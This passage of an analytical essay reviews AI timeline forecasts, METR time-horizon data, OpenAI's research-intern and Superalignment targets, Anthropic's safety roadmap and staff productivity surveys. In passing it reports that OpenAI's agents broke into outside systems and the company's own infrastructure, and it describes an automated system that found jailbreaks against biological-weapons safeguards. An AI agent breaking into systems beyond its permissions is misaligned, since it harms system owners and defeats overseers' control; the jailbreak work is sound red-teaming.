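| March 2026 | Make them 1.8 times as fast; complete most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast; complete most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast; complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do all or nearly all research engineering |
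| February 2027 | Do all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look like the table's entry for March 2026.

AI progress has been faster than Greenblatt's trend implied. In May, METR estimated that the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours at 80% reliability, more than seven months earlier than the trend implied. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Greenblatt's figures imply a doubling time of about six months, and at that rate going from 16 hours to 27 takes four and a half months.

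The size of this lead is uncertain. METR measured the 27-hour horizon on a new set of harder tasks, while Greenblatt had extrapolated from the old set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true horizon would be about 12 or 62 hours instead of 27.

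Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth probably came from this easier range, which makes the rapid growth since then more impressive.

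AI is still well behind the path that leads to powerful AI in March 2027. Greenblatt halved METR's results to convert them into performance on a company's own engineering tasks, which reduces 27 hours to 13.5, or a little under two working days. The path put AI at one-day tasks in March 2026 and two-week tasks in June, so by this measure November's public models were at the level the path required for about April. AI had advanced at a little under half the required speed since October 2025, faster than the quarter to a third Greenblatt had expected.

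Halving the time horizons inferred from benchmarks may still leave them too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with data on the same models from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. A company in that position seems unlikely to automate nearly all its research engineering by the end of December.

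The best outside evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, which had access to the company's models and some of its internal data. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That assessment dates from September 23, and the path did not require full automation until February.

METR's next investigation gave more support to Anthropic's forecast. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By his rule, even engineers working ten times as fast would not have doubled the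 pace. Either AI is helping with much more than engineering, or his rule understated the feedback loop, or METR's estimate is too high.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But even a twofold speed-up may be too small to meet the March 2027 date. Benjamin Todd has scored other AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. When he extrapolated Anthropic's internal data, he arrived at nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027, but the path required it by February of that year.

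Like Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra was a cautious forecaster who was surprised by AI progress in 2026. Cotra, who had since joined METR, made predictions for the year on January 14. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

Greenblatt also said in advance that if progress fell between his expectations and the path, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. According to most of the published evidence, progress in 2026 did fall between the two.

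### The definition, part by part

Software progress matters to the forecast because it could speed up everything else, but Amodei's definition covers much more than software. The ratings below apply his 2024 wording to what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Part of the definition | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proves unsolved theorems | Met | AI has proved conjectures that were open for decades |
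| Writes extremely good novels | Unclear | There is no agreed test |
| Writes difficult codebases from scratch | Unclear | AI completes multi-day tasks, but large codebases can take teams months |
| Is smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields | Unclear | Mathematics is strong; research judgement looks weaker |
| Can use text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet | Met | Commercial models can already do this |
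| Does so with more skill than the most capable people | Unmet | AI still falls short on many open-ended tasks |
| Works alone for days or weeks like a smart employee | Unmet | It can do so on some software tasks, but not reliably on ordinary work |
| Controls laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Unclear | The definition sets no standard of performance |
| Runs as millions of cooperating copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Unclear | Public evidence doesn't establish the number or the speed |

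Mathematics is the clearest success. In January 2026, Amodei could say only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

Mathematicians can check a proof, and developers can train AI on problems whose answers a computer can verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to work on and recognizing a good argument are a large part of what Nobel winners do, so these results matter more to Anthropic's definition of powerful AI than their small number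 might suggest.

Models also don't yet meet the requirement to work like a smart employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Models could soon meet the requirement on software tasks whose results can be checked. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about fourfold by July 2027, to around 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

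Meeting the whole definition is harder than meeting any one part of it. If six independent requirements each had a 90% chance of being met by a given date, the chance of meeting all six would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. But models tend to improve at many things at once, so the chance would be between 53% and 90%. A forecaster who pictures each part arriving on time can easily overestimate the chance that they all will.

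The definition that Anthropic sent to the White House was somewhat easier to meet. It required AI only to match Nobel winners, not exceed them, and it did not list millions of copies or superhuman speed among the required properties. Greenblatt treated the two definitions as roughly equivalent, but if AI comes close in 2027, people may disagree about which one to use to judge the forecast.

### Ninety percent of code

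In March 2025, Amodei also forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that within twelve months it might be "writing essentially all of the code". He did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure the share.

That November, Greenblatt concluded that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he found the situation complicated. At Anthropic, AI probably wrote most of the code engineers added to the permanent codebase, and a larger share of the scripts used once and discarded. AI's share rises if those scripts are counted, but probably falls if the count extends beyond Anthropic to all the code written at banks, hospitals and government offices.

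According to Axios, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026. In the essay Axios was covering, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic". In June he wrote that it was producing most of the code at major AI companies. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic, perhaps a few months late. Amodei later told Patel that he had been right "at least at some places", but he had not limited the claim that way in March 2025. The most natural interpretation is that he meant code in general, in which case the forecast missed its deadline.

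Even if he had been right about all code, this would have been weak evidence that powerful AI was close. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the working day writing code, and AI starts doing that part instantly. The other 70% still takes as long as before, so the engineer becomes only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). Amodei similarly notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that engineers also test software, manage computing systems and improve products, so an AI that writes all the code still doesn't do the whole job.

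### What the outcome will reveal about the forecasters

Once the deadline passes, we can compare the probabilities that Anthropic and Greenblatt gave to what happened. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly the result favors one forecaster. With Anthropic at 50% and Greenblatt at 6%, the ratios are:

Powerful AI does not arrive: 0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9 to 1 in favor of Greenblatt

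Powerful AI arrives: 0.50 / 0.06 ≈ 8 to 1 in favor of Anthropic

A reader who initially trusted both probabilities equally should be about 65% confident in Greenblatt's if the forecast fails, and about 89% confident in Anthropic's if it succeeds. A failure would shift the reader's confidence less because Anthropic, at 50%, would have considered failure as likely as success. It would take four such independent failures to outweigh one success.

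Anthropic's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by early 2027 (lower is better). Greenblatt's forecast scores 0.004 if it does not arrive and 0.88 if it does.

These results depend on the 50% that Greenblatt assumed for Anthropic. The company's different wordings could support a much lower or higher figure.

| Probability assigned to Anthropic | Failure favors Greenblatt by | Success favors Anthropic by |
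| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% ("could emerge") | 1.3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% (Greenblatt's assumption) | 1.9 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 80% (a strong reading of "we expect") | 4.7 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

Because Anthropic never gave a probability, it could play down a failure by pointing to "could emerge", or claim more credit for a success by pointing to "we expect". The fairest way to prevent this is to choose one probability before the result is known and use it to score the forecast whether it turns out right or wrong.

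If AI companies deliberately slowed down and powerful AI did not arrive by the July 2027 deadline, the failed forecast would be weaker evidence that Anthropic had misjudged the technology. In September 2026, Amodei called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

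## Targets that OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves

Nobody can score Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI until 2027, but the deadlines for several goals that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their own work have already passed. A company chooses such a goal, works toward it, and usually decides for itself whether it succeeded. OpenAI's best-known goal of this kind was to have an "automated research intern", an AI that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, by September 2026.

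### OpenAI's research intern

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goal in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* includes a caveat from the livestream that OpenAI might "be completely wrong" about these dates, but they were "what we currently think". Altman added in a written recap that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

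OpenAI presented this as a goal that may totally fail, which makes it a target, but The Information described it the next day as a "very specific prediction". OpenAI contributed to the confusion by using the language of forecasts, such as "plausible" and "what we currently think". The goal can't be given a Brier score because OpenAI didn't state a probability.

OpenAI also left the goal vague. In October 2025, Pachocki described a system that would greatly speed up human researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. He was more specific the following March, about halfway to the deadline. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), he said that researchers should be able to give the intern tasks that would take a person a few days.

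On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. It now defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The task length had not changed since March, but "well-defined" and "under human direction" were new. Both fit an ordinary intern, who gets clear assignments and has a supervisor. But delegating a task suggests handing it over and coming back for the result, while "under human direction" lets a researcher step in many times. The September definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of chips that Altman had said the intern would run on. OpenAI therefore settled on a fairly easy version of its goal, though it had never specified a harder one.

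### The evidence for the intern

OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), mostly reported how much researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power.

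*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the ratio of 3.1 measures how long agents run, not discoveries or productivity. If a researcher leaves four agents running for eight hours and three of them produce nothing useful, that still counts as four agent-workdays. The ratio is easy to misread as a measure of output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), for example, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

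Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort a success rate. For example, if agents succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and fail at 20, and the other 40 have uncertain outcomes, the reported rate is 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

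OpenAI published clearer figures on November 18. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks.

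These figures allow a rough estimate of how often agents would complete the tasks of a few days that OpenAI's definition mentions. In October, doubling a task's length from about three hours to about six cut the success rate by roughly a quarter. If each further doubling did the same, agents would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person three working days. The same method gives about 4% for March. The definition allows human help, which would raise both figures. It also sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that completes one in five of these tasks would count as able to do them, although few managers would be satisfied with an intern who succeeded that rarely.

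Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Outside tests partly support OpenAI. By November, METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The qualifier "well-defined" matters because an AI with the abilities of OpenAI's intern probably does exist for such tasks, but on the messier work inside the company it still fails more often than it succeeds at anything that takes a person longer than a couple of hours.

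Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also objected that the evidence was mostly about spending and volume. OpenAI itself called its measurements preliminary and wrote that research as a whole would probably speed up less than they suggested, because the work that AI can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

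### The automated researcher

OpenAI has not changed its second deadline, March 2028, but its description of the goal seems to have become less ambitious. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. In September 2026, OpenAI described one "that can work under human supervision". The supervision may be a safety precaution for a system that could work without it, but the new wording would also let OpenAI declare success with a system that needs supervision.

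TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated researcher by that date "and define what that means". OpenAI could make the result much more convincing by writing the definition now. It would need to specify how long the projects should last, how often the system must succeed and how much help it may receive. It would also need to let someone outside the company judge the results.

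Choosing what to study is probably the largest remaining gap. In March 2026, Pachocki said that AI could do experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers. The staff interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents keep contributing such insights, the gap could close well before 2028.

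### Why a met target is weak evidence of calibration

A company can make its own target come true. If the intern had been behind schedule in the spring of 2026, OpenAI could have moved researchers and chips onto it. Koch's employees, however, could do little to affect the elections and commodity prices in its prediction markets, so they had to judge the odds well or get lucky.

Suppose a company privately gives each of its projects a 70% chance of success. If the company is well calibrated, 70% of them will succeed, but if it is overconfident, perhaps only 40% will. A single success is therefore 1.75 times as likely if the company is well calibrated (0.70/0.40).

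Now suppose either company can rescue half of the projects that would otherwise fail, by adding staff or interpreting the goal generously. The well-calibrated company then reports success 85% of the time, and the overconfident one 70%, so the well-calibrated company is only 1.2 times as likely to report a success. The overconfident company is twice as likely to report a failure, with or without rescues (0.60/0.30 or 0.30/0.15). Missed targets can therefore be as informative about calibration as missed forecasts, while met targets are less informative. This assumes we know that the company was 70% confident in its targets. A perfectly calibrated company could meet nearly all of its goals if it publishes only those it considers nearly certain, or miss most of them if it publishes long shots.

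People can interpret a target generously without being dishonest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape what people at the company consider reasonable. His example was the belief that it would be good for humanity if their own company won the race to AGI. The same pressures could affect whether employees count an agent that needs frequent help as an intern. An outside judge would have less reason to say yes but would also know less about the work.

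OpenAI published a real forecast at about the same time as its intern target. In November 2025, *AI progress and recommendations* said OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The forecast was too cautious by more than a year, at least for mathematics.

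This forecast is better evidence about OpenAI's judgement than the intern target, although it also came without a number. Extra effort helps a company meet a target, but here it made the forecast wrong. OpenAI believed AGI was near and had strong reasons to promote its research, yet it underestimated what its own models would soon do. Most critics of AI companies would expect the opposite error.

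### Superalignment

OpenAI set its most ambitious safety target in July 2023, when it created a "Superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the work.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). According to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at the company by that August. Some of them continued similar projects on other teams, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

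The four years don't end until July 2027, but success looks unlikely. In September 2026, more than three-quarters of the way through, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI). According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote on the same day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer.

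If the problem remains unsolved in July 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the team's founders underestimated its difficulty or the company failed to support the work. Either way, anyone forecasting the result in 2023 should have allowed for the chance that OpenAI would lose interest or the team would fall apart. Kahneman's curriculum team left out the same possibility when they estimated how long their work would take. A forecaster who looks only at the technical problem will leave out resignations and changes of strategy, which are common in young companies.

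The short deadline came from a belief in rapid progress. A four-year limit makes sense for this problem only if AI much smarter than people might arrive in about that time. If that belief was right, dissolving the team was a worse mistake than if it was wrong.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's record is easier to examine because it publishes its safety goals with dates and keeps the old versions. It set the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on February 19, 2026. They cover the security of its models, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", a public promise that helps get many departments to cooperate. The goals are therefore targets rather than predictions, but Anthropic also stated how confident it was about some of them.

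The table combines the roadmap as of October 19, 2026, with Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped. The table splits the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" into three parts because Anthropic gave those parts different levels of confidence.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two under way by April 2 |
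| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29; Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that can prove which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None | Built; Anthropic now describes the aim more broadly |
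| Publish ambitious policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared complete July 8 |
| Keep Claude's constitution current and check training data against it | October 1, 2026 | Moderate | Constitution kept current; routine data checks stopped; goal retired |
| Assess models' alignment and thoroughly test the methods | October 1, 2026 | High | Assessments done, tests less extensive than intended; goal retired |
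| Use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in those assessments | October 1, 2026 | Moderate | Used in all recent system cards; goal retired |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None in summary | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | None in summary | Open |
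| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | None in summary | Open |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | None in summary | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | None in summary | Open; Anthropic added two areas in October |

Anthropic's jailbreak goal is the most convincing success. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find one. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participating outsiders combined. It had a technical plan but warned that research progress is hard to predict.

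Anthropic then ran its automated system on the same eight questions about biological weapons it had given the participants, against three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed a day or two, while the participants had taken weeks or months. Anthropic graded its own work here too, but it had announced the standard eight months earlier and compared the system with people outside the company. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison did not.

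The alignment goals are harder to grade. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data regularly for conflicts with Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave. It stopped running these checks routinely after they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a sensible reason to stop, but the goal called for a systematic process. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't tested its alignment arguments as extensively as it intended, although it had expressed high confidence in that part of the work. On October 19, after the deadline had passed, it announced that it was retiring the whole goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals were most useful.

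Anthropic's score depends heavily on how leniently its goals are graded. Suppose "high confidence" means 90% and "moderate" means 60%. Six finished or retired items in the table have a stated confidence, three high and three moderate. If all six count as successes, Anthropic's Brier score is 0.085, which is very good. If the data checks and the testing of alignment methods count as failures, the score worsens to 0.25, the same as if Anthropic had said 50% every time. On this stricter count, Anthropic met two of the three goals at each confidence level, so its stated confidence didn't separate the easier goals from the harder ones. Six items are too few to judge its calibration.

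Changes to the goals cause a similar problem. Outsiders can see each change because the archive keeps the original wording, but they cannot easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver. Anthropic wrote that it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it could not carry them out. When it moved the date for the secure research environment by four and a half months, it said the staff were needed for more urgent security improvements. In July it changed the 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution, which it called a clarification. The 90 days would now start when it deployed a model trained on the new version, rather than when it revised the document internally.

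The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic calls the roadmap's items "public goals" and not commitments. He also found the roadmap "mostly very high level". The softer status has one advantage for measuring calibration, because a company that faces serious consequences for missing a goal will publish only easy ones. But several of the goals were easy anyway. Starting at least one project within six weeks hardly tests foresight, and Anthropic can meet the goal about the pace of AI by explaining why it has no proposal.

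Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, and says it expects to have accomplished most of the goals in its roadmap by then. But its broadest security goal, making most of a long list of improvements, isn't due until July 2027. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed", a period that runs to May 2028. Its security planners apparently used a wider range of dates than the company's official forecast of early 2027.

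Anthropic may also have been too pessimistic about security. It doubted that isolated networks were feasible, but five months later, in October, it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", though this is a smaller task than isolating its research.

### Are capability targets met more often than safety targets?

OpenAI's record suggests that safety targets are missed more often than capability targets. OpenAI declared its capability target met on time but ended its main long-term safety program within a year. Brockman and Sutskever's early forecast about solving safety was also wrong, though so was their forecast for robotics, which means their errors were not limited to safety.

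Anthropic has met most of the safety goals that have come due, at least approximately. Whether a company meets a goal seems to depend more on how broad the goal is than on whether it concerns capability or safety. Companies usually succeed when the goal is to write a report, build a prototype or beat a measured baseline, and usually fail when it is to "solve" a field by a given year. OpenAI's "research intern" goal was between these in breadth until the company defined it narrowly enough to declare success. The comparison also mixes two companies and includes only one capability target, which is far too few to estimate a success rate.

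Commercial pressure favors capability targets, since better models bring in revenue and OpenAI's researchers can use a better coding agent the same day. But safety concerns sometimes take priority. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a major form of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems and the company's own research infrastructure. About a month after the pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target.

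Rapid progress in AI can also help with some safety goals and hinder others. Anthropic's automated system found jailbreaks ahead of schedule partly because AI is now good at searching for them, and more capable models should be better at it. Alignment may become harder, because more capable systems can be more difficult to monitor, as OpenAI acknowledged in September. A company that expects AI to improve quickly should therefore be more confident of meeting goals like finding jailbreaks by a given date, and less confident of meeting goals like alignment.

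## How AI staff judge their own speed-up

Many forecasts of AGI start from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up the people who build it, so an error in that estimate can move the forecast date by years. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff felt roughly four times as productive with its newest model as they would with no AI. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this was very unlikely to be true of their work as a whole. He wrote that if he believed it, he would expect AI that could take over a company's coding to be about 1.3 years away instead of four.

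### A trial with experienced programmers

The best test of whether people can judge their own speed-up is a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

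METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions.

| | Effect of AI on time per task | As a speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
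| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they had expected it to speed them up and finished the study believing it had. Doing the work barely changed their view. They could still tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with AI and without it.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and it slowed people down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues think overconfidence in AI was a likely cause, because the programmers were free to ignore AI but expected it to help.

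The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. It does not show that AI slows down programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues thought people starting small new projects might gain a lot. The evidence that the programmers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence of a slowdown, because even if AI added only 2% to their time, they were wrong to think it had saved them 20%.

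### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (a speed-up of about 1.2x) and by 4% for the new ones (about 1.04x). Neither result rules out no speed-up at all. For the returning programmers, the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

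METR thought both figures were probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

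A trial can substantially underestimate the speed-up from AI if programmers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes eight of them 1.2 times as fast and the other two ten times as fast. If the programmer withholds those two, the trial will measure a speed-up of 1.2x. Over all ten tasks, the time falls from 100 hours to about 69, so the true speed-up is about 1.46x.

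METR also had trouble timing the work of people who ran several AI agents at once, because they often worked on something else while an agent was busy and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

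Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in the month METR's second experiment began. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, on average, they felt 50% more productive with AI and recalled a 20% gain a year earlier. The *Claude at Work Survey* asked how much more they got done in the same time. The highest answer available was "more than 100%", so people who thought they had slightly more than doubled their output gave the same answer as people who thought they had increased it tenfold. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so employees who doubted that the company's product helped them could not say so anonymously.

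Respondents also said that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI. This included exploratory research and "nice-to-have" work such as interactive charts. They used AI in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work was new. If we treat these percentages as shares of output and assume the new work has no value, the 50% productivity gain shrinks to about 26%. The new work presumably has some value, but people may not consider how much when they estimate their productivity.

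The estimates rose quickly in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or 2.5x, according to a comment under the forum version of Greenblatt's post. The one person who answered 700% contributed 44 of those 152 percentage points.

Anthropic gave the next figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It said the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 2x and 8x is 4x, while their ordinary average is 5x. Anthropic did not publish the question or say how many people had answered it. In June, it reported that the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was also about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own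 code*. This may have been the same poll.

Anthropic had reasons to doubt its employees' first impressions. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with its previous model. In the first weeks of use, some employees said that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries were cases where the model had carried out a person's plan well. Anthropic mostly checked positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that people had underrated.

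### What the figures measure

These estimates differ partly because "productivity" can mean several things. Greenblatt prefers to measure how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. He guessed about 1.55x for Anthropic in April, and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He has privately given other forecasters a figure of 1.7x for AI research work. He stressed that these were rough guesses, but he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose something closer to 1.5x than 4x.

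A different question is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answer can be much higher, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise skip or do more simply. An employee might use AI to build ten charts that would have taken a week by hand, but without AI would have made only one.

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 0.84x | Speed on tasks chosen in advance |
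| METR's second experiment, from August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x | Speed on the tasks people were willing to submit |
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | 1.5x | Self-reported output in the same time |
| Anthropic staff, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5x | Self-reported productivity |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | About 4x | Self-reported productivity compared with no AI |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.55x | How much faster staff would have to work to replace AI |
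| Anthropic engineers, spring 2026 | 8x | Code merged per day compared with 2024 |

Even an accurate report that coding takes a quarter of the time is compatible with a small overall gain. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 20 for waiting on experiments, 25 for deciding what to try, and 15 for checking results. AI makes the coding four times as fast, so it now takes 10 hours and the project takes 70. The speed-up is 100/70, or 1.43x. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

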